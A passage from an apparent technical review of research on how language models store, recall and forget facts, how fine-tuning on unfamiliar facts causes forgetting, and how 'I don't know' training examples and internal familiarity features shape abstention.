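*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six tests on the same models and multiple-choice questions. One uses the probability of the model's answer, another uses the model's stated confidence, and a third trains a classifier on its internal activations. The other three prompt the model to reconsider its answer, prompt it to say whether it needs more information, or add "none of the above" to the options.

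How often the tests agreed depended heavily on the dataset. For Mistral-7B, the stated-confidence test and the "none of the above" test gave the same label to 54% of questions from MMLU, a set of academic exam questions. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, they agreed on only 7%.

If two tests each labelled a random half of the questions as known, they would agree on about 50% of them. With 7% agreement, one test labels as known nearly every question that the other labels as unknown, and poorly chosen thresholds are a likely cause. Zhao and colleagues found that the standard procedure sometimes set the threshold as high as 0.98, which labels almost every question as unknown, or as low as 0.01, which labels almost every question as known. The 7% is therefore weak evidence that the tests differ on which particular facts the model knows.

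Their finding that individual tests are unstable is harder to explain away. On MMLU, reordering the answer options changed which questions each test labelled unknown. They also added one worked example to the prompt for the answer-probability test on Mistral-7B. The labels barely changed, but among the questions labelled known both with and without the example, the model gave the same answer only 68% of the time. Because the questions were multiple-choice, at least one of its two answers to each of the other 32% was wrong, even though the test labelled the answer known both times. The tests weren't reliably more stable on larger models.

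None of the six tests counts correct answers over repeated samples, and multiple-choice questions have their own problems, such as sensitivity to option order. The study therefore can't show how often SliCK and semantic entropy would disagree on open questions. It does suggest that developers should check whether small changes to the prompt change their labels before they use those labels to build training data.

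### Facts that are stored but not recalled

All the tests that rely on generated answers assume that a model can produce what it knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this assumption on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question, the score is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer ranks above the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

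The ranking can use the probability the model gives each answer, or a simple classifier trained to judge correctness from the model's internal activations. If the classifier ranks answers better than any method based on the model's output probabilities, the model has hidden knowledge.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The two right answers and four wrong ones form eight pairs. Ranking by these probabilities put the right answer first in three of them, so $K$ was 0.375. The classifier ranked all eight pairs correctly and scored "Volvo Buses" highest, although the model hadn't produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

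Across about 1,700 questions, the classifier found 40% more knowledge on average than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer first even though all 1,000 samples were wrong. The result depends on which wrong answers are in the comparison, and one marking error can change whether a question counts as perfectly known. The three models had already been trained as assistants, so the figures may not apply to base models.

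Calderon and colleagues looked for stored facts without using a model's activations. They gave the model the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact appears, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The passage didn't contain the answer, and they chose facts that would be hard to guess from it. If the model was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as stored.

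By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first, they failed the four-question test on about a quarter to a third of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as many of the rare facts (94.5%) as of the popular ones (99.5%), but it recalled only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Smaller models lacked many of the facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of them, and the largest, with 27 billion, had failed to store 23%. The facts all came from Wikipedia, which models probably see more often in training than specialist or private documents, so storage rates may be lower for facts from those documents.

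Letting a model reason before it answers recovers many stored facts. Calderon and colleagues found that, with reasoning, models trained to reason gave the right answer for 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but didn't recall directly, and for a far smaller share of facts they hadn't stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning produced correct answers that didn't appear in up to 100 samples without it. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of one set of hard factual questions correctly without reasoning, and 26.2% when they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Recalling related facts helped more, but models that invented facts while reasoning were more likely to give a false final answer.

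By default, even reasoning models may recall less than they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that these models don't do their best reasoning on recall questions unless the prompt asks them to think step by step, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

### Choosing labels for each remedy

An "unknown" label therefore shows only that the model didn't produce the answer under the test conditions. The fact may still be in its weights. The practical response is to test the model the way people will use it. If the assistant will answer immediately, a fact it recalls only after reasoning is effectively unknown. If it will reason first, a test without reasoning will label too many facts unknown.

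If a developer mislabels a stored fact as unknown when removing unfamiliar claims from demonstrations, the demonstrations lose one claim. In abstention data, the same mistake trains the model to say "I don't know" about something it could have recalled with a different question or some reasoning. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence before writing an abstention example than before cutting a claim, for instance by also testing the model with reasoning and with reversed questions.

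The abstention data could then leave out facts between the two extremes. Removing them from the ordinary demonstrations as well would hurt performance, because Gekhman and colleagues found that training on MaybeKnown facts gave better overall results than training only on HighlyKnown ones.

The effect of training on a fact that the model has stored but can't recall is less clear. The model gives the answer "Volvo Buses" almost no probability, so the loss is as high as it would be for a fact it had never seen. By Schulman's and Goldberg's argument, training on this answer could encourage guessing. It could also teach the model to use knowledge it already has. Neither *Inside-Out* nor *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* fine-tuned models on such facts, so until someone does, the cautious choice is to treat them as unknown when filtering demonstrations.

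## What training on unfamiliar facts does to facts the model knew

Labels such as SliCK's let researchers test whether unfamiliar facts in demonstrations do harm. Gekhman and colleagues developed SliCK for this purpose and ran the original experiment on PaLM 2-S. Their results, and most of the work that followed, are about models forgetting facts rather than fabricating them.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

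Each training set contained 6,142 short questions with answers, in 12 types such as where a place is or who somebody married. The researchers kept the size and the mix of question types constant, varied the share of Unknown facts from 0% to 100%, and trained the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data). By then the model had memorised every answer in its training set.

No subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it learned in pre-training. It got almost all the Unknown test questions wrong whichever set it trained on. A lower test score therefore mostly meant that the model had lost facts it knew before.

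Accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points as the share of Unknown facts rose. Each Unknown example replaced a known one, so a shortage of known facts could have caused the drop. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples from each training set and trained on the rest.

The effect of Unknown examples depended on how long training lasted. Accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. When training stopped at this peak, models did about equally well with and without Unknown examples. After 50 epochs, models trained with Unknown examples did much worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between the peak and epoch 50.

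The likely reason is that the model learned Unknown facts much more slowly. At the peak it could answer most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. A new association takes many steps to build, even though unfamiliar facts have the highest loss and so change the weights the most at each step. A known answer only needs to become a little more probable.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear regression. If $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set, test accuracy in per cent is roughly

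$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

This equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and epochs ($R^2 = 0.86$). It implies that when half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy with this training set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs, which is also 4.2 points. The close match is partly luck, because the model had already learned a few Unknown facts by the peak.

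Performance also fell on seven types of question that were absent from training, though by less (up to 6 points). For these questions, the coefficients were +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones ($R^2 = 0.95$). Learning the locations of unfamiliar places thus made the model worse at naming the founders of organisations it knew. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers not based on its knowledge. But they tested only one model, and later experiments point to another explanation.

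### Why the best-known facts were not the best training data

If Unknown facts do harm, training only on facts the model always gets right might be safest. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training on one SliCK category at a time, again with 6,142 examples. The table gives accuracy on all the test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones alone.

| Training facts | All questions, at the peak | All questions, after 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, at the peak | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 epochs |
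|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, 3.1 points higher than training on HighlyKnown facts. About 2.5 of those points came from test questions that were themselves MaybeKnown, which made up about a quarter of the test set. Accuracy on these questions was 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown facts and 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts.

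A plausible explanation is that HighlyKnown examples teach the model little beyond the format, because the right answer already has a high probability. On MaybeKnown examples, wrong answers also have substantial probability, so training may teach the model to favor right answers it has only partly learned. The natural mix did just as well at the peak, so a training set needs some MaybeKnown facts but doesn't have to consist entirely of them.

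The Unknown row has the clearest evidence of forgetting. After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts alone, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown test questions wrong, although the base model had answered all of them correctly.

Training on half-known facts can also weaken a model's knowledge of other facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone and then repeated the SliCK test on about 169,000 facts. More than half of the MaybeKnown facts became HighlyKnown. But of the 34,426 facts that had been HighlyKnown, 3,952 dropped to MaybeKnown and 3,192 dropped further, to WeaklyKnown or Unknown.

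Some of this movement is noise. When Li and colleagues tested the unchanged model twice, about 9% of HighlyKnown facts dropped to MaybeKnown, but none fell further. The 3,192 are therefore probably real losses. Llama 3 8B lost only 381 in the same way, so the number of losses varies between models.

They then ran a second stage of training on the facts that had become MaybeKnown, mixed with a 20% sample of the HighlyKnown ones. Test accuracy rose from 33.0% to 33.8% for Qwen2 and from 39.2% to 39.6% for Llama 3, and further rounds didn't help Qwen2. Restricting training to partly known facts appears to limit forgetting but not eliminate it.

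### Measuring forgetting directly

Overall accuracy combines results on facts that the model knew well, half knew and didn't know. Kaplan and colleagues separated them by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then testing it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. Any drop in accuracy on these held-out facts is factual forgetting in the strict sense.

In the first one or two epochs the model learned the question format, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. It then fell by about 15 points, to 78%, as the model learned the Unknown facts. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at about 96%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, losing 11 to 12 points.

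Accuracy fell more on half-known facts. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, the small model's accuracy dropped from about 64% to 43%. Training on HighlyKnown facts alone avoided most of that loss, but it lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 16% to below 5%. This is further evidence against building a training set only from the model's best-known facts.

### Freezing weights and self-distillation

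A developer who wants demonstrations to teach only a style of answering can try to stop the model from learning the facts in them. Kaplan and colleagues did this by freezing some of the weights, so training left them unchanged. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store many facts. The table gives the results for the small model.

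| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Gate and up matrices of the feed-forward layers | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Down matrix of the feed-forward layers | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The model kept more of the old facts when it learned fewer of the new ones. Training only the attention layers prevented nearly all the forgetting, and the model still answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. However, the weights that need to be frozen depend on the model. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attention layers could learn enough new facts to cause forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to a single matrix within those layers.

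Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while keeping its predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on the full mixture with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta).$$

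The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, controls the weight of the second. For each token position, the second term compares the teacher's probabilities $p^{\text{teacher}}$ for the next token with the model's own probabilities $p_\theta$, both at a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = \text{average of } \tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right).$$

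The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Penalizing it therefore discourages every change in the model's predictions, including changes that learning the new fact doesn't require.

With this loss, held-out accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. Self-distillation ended with 91% held-out accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for four methods that limit changes to the weights rather than to the predictions. In a related experiment, comparing only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as comparing the whole vocabulary, while comparing 76 random tokens didn't help. The protection seems to come from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

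Real demonstrations contain far fewer bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca. They measured factual knowledge with 229 held-out questions. To measure general quality, they had another model compare the trained model's answers to 200 instructions with reference answers.

Factual accuracy ended at 79.5% after ordinary SFT, 7.4 points below the highest accuracy any run reached. Self-distillation ended 1.7 points below that high, and attention-only training 0.9 points below. The judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers to the references 52% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary SFT, 47% for attention-only training and 39% for the base model.

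The effect on Alpaca is modest when measured from the base model, since ordinary SFT lowered accuracy by 2.6 points from 82.0%, or about six of the 229 questions. Most of the 7.4-point drop was the loss of gains the model had made early in training. The result still matters in practice because neither remedy required the developer to label Alpaca examples as known or unknown.

### Habit, capacity or interference

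These experiments establish that new facts cause forgetting but not how. Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Habit:** SFT teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows. Any set of unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- **Capacity:** the model has limited room for facts, so new ones displace old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old ones broadly.
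- **Interference:** the model represents similar things in similar ways, so a change to its answer for one place also changes its answers for places like it. The damage should then depend on how closely the new places resemble the old ones.

To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of invented places. Some places had blended names like "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

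The name-like places lowered held-out accuracy by several points even in small numbers, and by 39 points when there were a million of them. Random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. This result is hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation, because a million facts about identifiers presumably take up at least as much capacity as a million facts about names.

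Training on 10,000 new facts caused a drop of 10.3 points when the places had purely name-like names. The drop was 7.2 points when one piece of each name was replaced with a random one, 3.8 when two were replaced, and 2.1 when the names were pure identifiers. The base model's internal representations of these four groups followed the same order before any fine-tuning, with the name-like places most similar to real cities and the pure identifiers least similar.

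The results also count against a general habit of guessing, whatever the question is about, since the model practised answering unknown questions equally often in each case. They don't rule out a narrower habit, such as guessing about strings that begin with "Loc_" while still answering carefully about ordinary names. Such a habit might also spread by degrees to similar strings.

However, measurements inside the model favour interference. Kaplan and colleagues found that the representations of held-out places shifted by about 5% during training with random identifiers and 11% with name-like places. With name-like places, self-distillation kept the shift near 5% and prevented most of the forgetting.

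### Milan and Bergadena in the formula

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of how a network could store pairs. Each place $x$ has a key $k_x$, a vector that represents it inside the network, and each country $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that adds up the stored pairs, and the logit for country $y$ when the question is about place $x$ is

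$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x,$$

where $f(x)$ is the country stored for $x$. The network answers with the country whose logit is highest. It places Milan in Italy as long as $s_{\text{Italy}}(\text{Milan})$ is larger than $s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Milan})$ and every other rival.

One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece", with learning rate $\eta$, adds a new term to the same matrix:

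$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}.$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average of the country vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step therefore raises Greece relative to the model's present guesses. Its effect on Milan follows from multiplying the new term by Milan's key:

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle.$$

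The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The first factor is the push towards or away from country $y$, and it would be the same whatever the invented place was called. The second is the overlap between the two places, which determines how much of the push applies to Milan.

Suppose that Milan's logits are 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece, and that training raises Bergadena's logit for Greece by 4. In the base model, the average similarity to real cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, was 0.71 for name-like places and 0.45 for random identifiers. At a similarity of 0.71, Milan's logit for Greece rises by about 2.8, from 3 to 5.8. If its logit for Italy doesn't change, the model places Milan in Greece. At a similarity of 0.45, the logit for Greece rises by 1.8, to 4.8, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

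With many new facts, the small pushes accumulate. For a known place $h$ and $M$ new ones, the approximate chance of forgetting is

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2.$$

Here $m_h$ is the margin by which the right answer outscored the best wrong answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the vectors, and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting is more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger margin. This would explain why MaybeKnown facts are forgotten more, since their right answers have small margins.

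The formula can't predict how much a model will forget from the measured similarities alone. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of about 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places with a similarity of 0.71 give about 5,000. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused less. Perhaps part of the measured similarity is common to all inputs, and the known examples in the training mixture correct the errors it would cause.

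The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed and that every new fact has a different answer. In the experiments, however, the keys moved, and many of the invented places were in the same country. Kaplan and colleagues therefore offer the account as a guide to which new facts will do more damage, not to how much damage they will do.

### The wording of the question

Their test varied the place name but not the question. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the question also matters. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the birth year, death year, degree subject and university of 2,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about these attributes, using unfamiliar people for one attribute and familiar people for the other three.

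When the birth years in training were unfamiliar, the model got 25% of other people's known birth years right, compared with 55% for a model trained entirely on familiar people. It got 62% of death years right, compared with 65%. The names were equally similar in both cases, and both answers are years, so overlap between names can't explain why the gap was larger for birth years. But practice on familiar death years probably protected those facts.

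A further experiment avoided that problem by rewording questions that required a step of reasoning. After training on unfamiliar people, accuracy on the original questions was 26% lower than after training on familiar ones. It was 17% lower on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and 7% lower on questions with the same meaning but different wording. The interference account is consistent with these results if a key represents the whole question and not just the name in it.

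Dang and colleagues also found that the damage was worst when every example of an attribute was unfamiliar, even if there were few of them. Keeping some familiar examples of the same attribute reduced the damage. In the damaged models, the attention layers gave less weight to the person's name. This looks like a narrow version of the habit explanation, in which the model learns to answer a certain kind of question from its wording because the name never helps.

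Most of this damage was reversible. The researchers trained a model on unfamiliar facts for the first 80% of the data and on familiar facts for the last 20%. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained only on familiar facts, and clearly more accurate than one trained on the same examples shuffled together. Accuracy also recovered substantially for an attribute that the last 20% didn't cover. Much of what the model seemed to have forgotten must therefore still have been in its weights.

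The losses appeared after as little as one epoch, and also in a model with 32 billion parameters. Part of each loss may come from a lack of training on familiar examples of the attribute, rather than from harm done by the unfamiliar ones. Even so, early stopping alone isn't a reliable safeguard when a whole category of demonstrations is unfamiliar to the model.

### Guessing about things the model never knew

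The interference results weaken the case that a guessing habit explains forgetting, but they don't refute Schulman and Goldberg, who were mainly concerned with fabrication. The habit they described changes answers only about facts the model doesn't know, so their argument gives little reason to expect a model to forget where Milan is.

These experiments also did not measure fabrication. Gekhman and colleagues included Unknown questions in their main test, but the model had not been trained to abstain and got them wrong both before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy scores don't show whether a wrong answer changed from hesitant to confident. Kaplan and colleagues tested held-out facts that the model had known to some degree.

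Some evidence suggests that fabrication and forgetting have different origins. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. As soon as the models learned facts about particular individuals, before any fine-tuning, they began to make overconfident predictions about people absent from their training data. Fine-tuning on biographies of new people then quickly corrupted the stored facts about the original people.

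That supports the suspicion that base models already guess, but doesn't show whether unfamiliar demonstrations make the guessing worse. Becker and colleagues report better abstention on the UnknownBench benchmark after they removed unfamiliar claims from real demonstrations. But their rewritten data also included some abstentions, which could explain part of the improvement.

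## How abstention examples change answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how fine-tuning affects a model's answers about things it never knew, which the experiments on forgetting don't show. They changed the target answers on unfamiliar examples, kept the rest of the training the same, and found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions come to resemble those targets. A developer can therefore make a model more likely to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer by using that response as the target for unfamiliar examples.

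### One guess for every unfamiliar question

Suppose a model is learning to answer questions about people's birthplaces. If pre-training has already linked a person's name to the place, a small change in the weights makes the right answer likely. If it hasn't, the name gives little help, and memorising the answer takes many passes through the data. The model can lower the loss faster by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to be and making the same prediction for all of them.

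Kang and colleagues call this prediction an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer of example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The guess $P$ does not depend on the prompt, so it is the single set of probabilities with the lowest loss across all the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and uses it when a new question is unfamiliar.

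In SFT, the best guess for an unfamiliar question reproduces the mix of targets in the unfamiliar examples. If answer $y$ is the target in $n_y$ of $N$ such examples, their total loss is $-\sum_y n_y \log P(y)$, which is lowest when $P(y) = n_y/N$.

The mix of targets also determines how much loss remains. If the targets are four letters in equal numbers, the best guess has a loss of about 1.39 per example. With two letters in equal numbers, the loss is 0.69, and if every target is "I don't know", it is zero. The model can therefore fit abstention examples perfectly without learning any new facts, as long as it can tell which questions are unfamiliar.

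The formula is a simplification, because a real model also uses the wording of the question. If the question asks for an unknown person's birthplace, the model will name a town rather than a date. A more realistic formula would have a separate guess for each type of question the model can recognise. If models work this way, abstention examples about people might have less effect on answers about chemical compounds.

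### Changing the guess in Llama 2

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta. For MMLU, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. This definition is loose because it includes many questions the model would usually get right. They balanced the training data so half the examples were familiar.

One model trained on targets spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A second model trained on the same mix for familiar examples, but its targets for unfamiliar examples were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

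A preference for B and C has no practical use, which makes it a good test. The second model can't have learned it from pre-training or from the familiar examples, so it must have learned it from the unfamiliar ones.

The researchers then used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They trained three models, changing only the targets:

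- **True answers:** every example kept its correct answer.
- **Abstention on unfamiliar examples:** these examples had the target "I don't know", and the familiar ones kept their correct answers.
- **Abstention at random:** the same number of examples had the target "I don't know", but the researchers chose them without regard to familiarity.

The first two models gave mostly correct answers to familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, the model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers, while the model trained to abstain on unfamiliar examples said "I don't know" more often. The third model abstained about equally often whether a question was familiar or not.

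### Why the random control matters

The third model, the random control, rules out the explanation that any set of abstention examples reduces mistakes by making a model more cautious. Its training data contained "I don't know" as often as the other abstention model's did, but the control did not learn when to say it.

Suppose 40% of all training examples have the target "I don't know". If the developer assigns that target at random, it appears in about 40% of the familiar examples and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Familiarity then doesn't help the model predict the target, so the model fits the data best by abstaining 40% of the time on every question. It withholds 40% of the answers it knows and still guesses on 60% of the questions it can't answer.

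The two models could have the same coverage on a mixed set of questions, so a developer who measures only how often a model abstains can't tell whether the training worked. The developer has to compare the abstention rate on questions the base model could answer with the rate on questions it couldn't.

Abstention examples copied from another model probably fall between the two cases, since the two models' gaps only partly overlap.

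The experiment did not include a model trained only on familiar examples, so it does not compare abstention with filtering. The formula does not cover such a model, which would have no unfamiliar targets to imitate. The model would presumably guess as it learned to in pre-training.

### The same fallback in reward models

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where the rewards determine whether the best blind guess is an answer or an abstention, and in reward models, which score answers. A reward model learned to score unfamiliar answers as correct when all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct, and as incorrect when they were all incorrect.

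A reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims encourages the assistant to make them. To prevent this, the researchers trained a reward model on answers sampled from Llama 2 itself. Topics unfamiliar to the reward model were then also unfamiliar to the model that wrote the answers, so most of the unfamiliar claims in its training data were false and had low scores. For comparison, they trained another reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which had more knowledge.

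In biographies, 47% of the claims were true after SFT alone. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 64% with the one trained on Llama 2's own. For the plots of books and films, the corresponding figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The SFT model's answer about the puppet show *Sam and Friends* included two made-up characters, a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The answer from the model trained with the more cautious rewards described the show only as a series of short films with puppets. The show was not a series of films, but this answer contained far fewer claims.

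### Relabelling unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tried abstention examples on PaLM 2-S, using the training set in which half the facts were Unknown. They replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know" and left the other answers unchanged. At the best point in training, the model attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the original answers, it attempted every question and got 43.0% right.

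A model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions just by skipping hard ones, so this figure makes the improvement look simpler than it is. The table shows the outcomes per 100 test questions.

| Training targets for Unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, at the peak | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", at the peak | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Original answers, after 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
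| "I don't know", after 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the peak, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36, and wrong ones from 57 to about 22. The model lost roughly one correct answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A quiz player would rather have the 43 correct answers, but someone looking up a drug dose would probably accept fewer correct answers to avoid wrong ones.

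The abstentions were also far from random. If the original model had skipped the same share of questions at random, it would have given about 25 correct answers and 33 wrong ones. The relabelled model gave 11 more correct answers and 11 fewer wrong ones.

Relabelling also removed most of the damage from long training. Accuracy on attempted questions was still 61.8% after 50 epochs, though the model attempted slightly fewer questions. This is likely because the model no longer had to memorise thousands of unfamiliar facts, so there was less to interfere with the facts it already knew.

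If interference between similar questions explains forgetting, learning to say "I don't know" about one obscure town should also make that answer slightly more likely for similar towns, including some the model knows. The drop in attempted questions, from 58.7% to 55.6%, is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it. The experiment also used only one model, and the test questions were of the same 12 types as the training questions.

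### Signals of familiarity inside the model

Abstention examples can work only if something inside the model differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each active on only some inputs. They asked the base model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

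One feature was active mainly on known entities, such as LeBron James, and another mainly on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. This pattern held for all four types of entity. The researchers then raised each feature's activation in the chat version of the model, which Google had trained to abstain. Raising the unknown-entity feature made the model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even on a question about a famous player. Raising the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown.

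Because the features came from the base model, Ferrando and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing mechanism. That would make abstention training much easier, because the model could already tell which names it recognises and the examples would only have to teach it to say "I don't know" when it doesn't recognise one.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" pathway is on by default. When a question is about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this pathway and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress it enough, so the model responds that it lacks the information. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

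The suppression can also happen by mistake. Anthropic found that if the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the known-entity features may still turn off the default refusal to answer, and the model then makes up an answer. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

### How much of the mechanism these features explain

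Forcing a feature to an extreme value can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that feature. Che and Li (2026) tested this on Gemma's unknown-entity feature in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. Strong steering raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities, much as Ferrando and colleagues had found. But when they set the feature to a high value within its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

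They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matching questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in abstention, and doing the same with the known-entity feature reproduced 5%, but neither result was clearly different from zero. These two features track familiarity but seem to account for little of the model's usual decision to abstain.

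Che and Li then tried a broader signal, the average difference in internal activity between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this signal into questions about known entities reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown entities eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, copying the signal reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. The Llama result suggests that the model carries the same information in several places, so removing one copy has little effect. No one has yet shown a single internal signal that controls abstention in the same way across models.

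Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that affect the decision instead of starting from a feature. They measured each model's preference just before its first word with the margin

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x),$$

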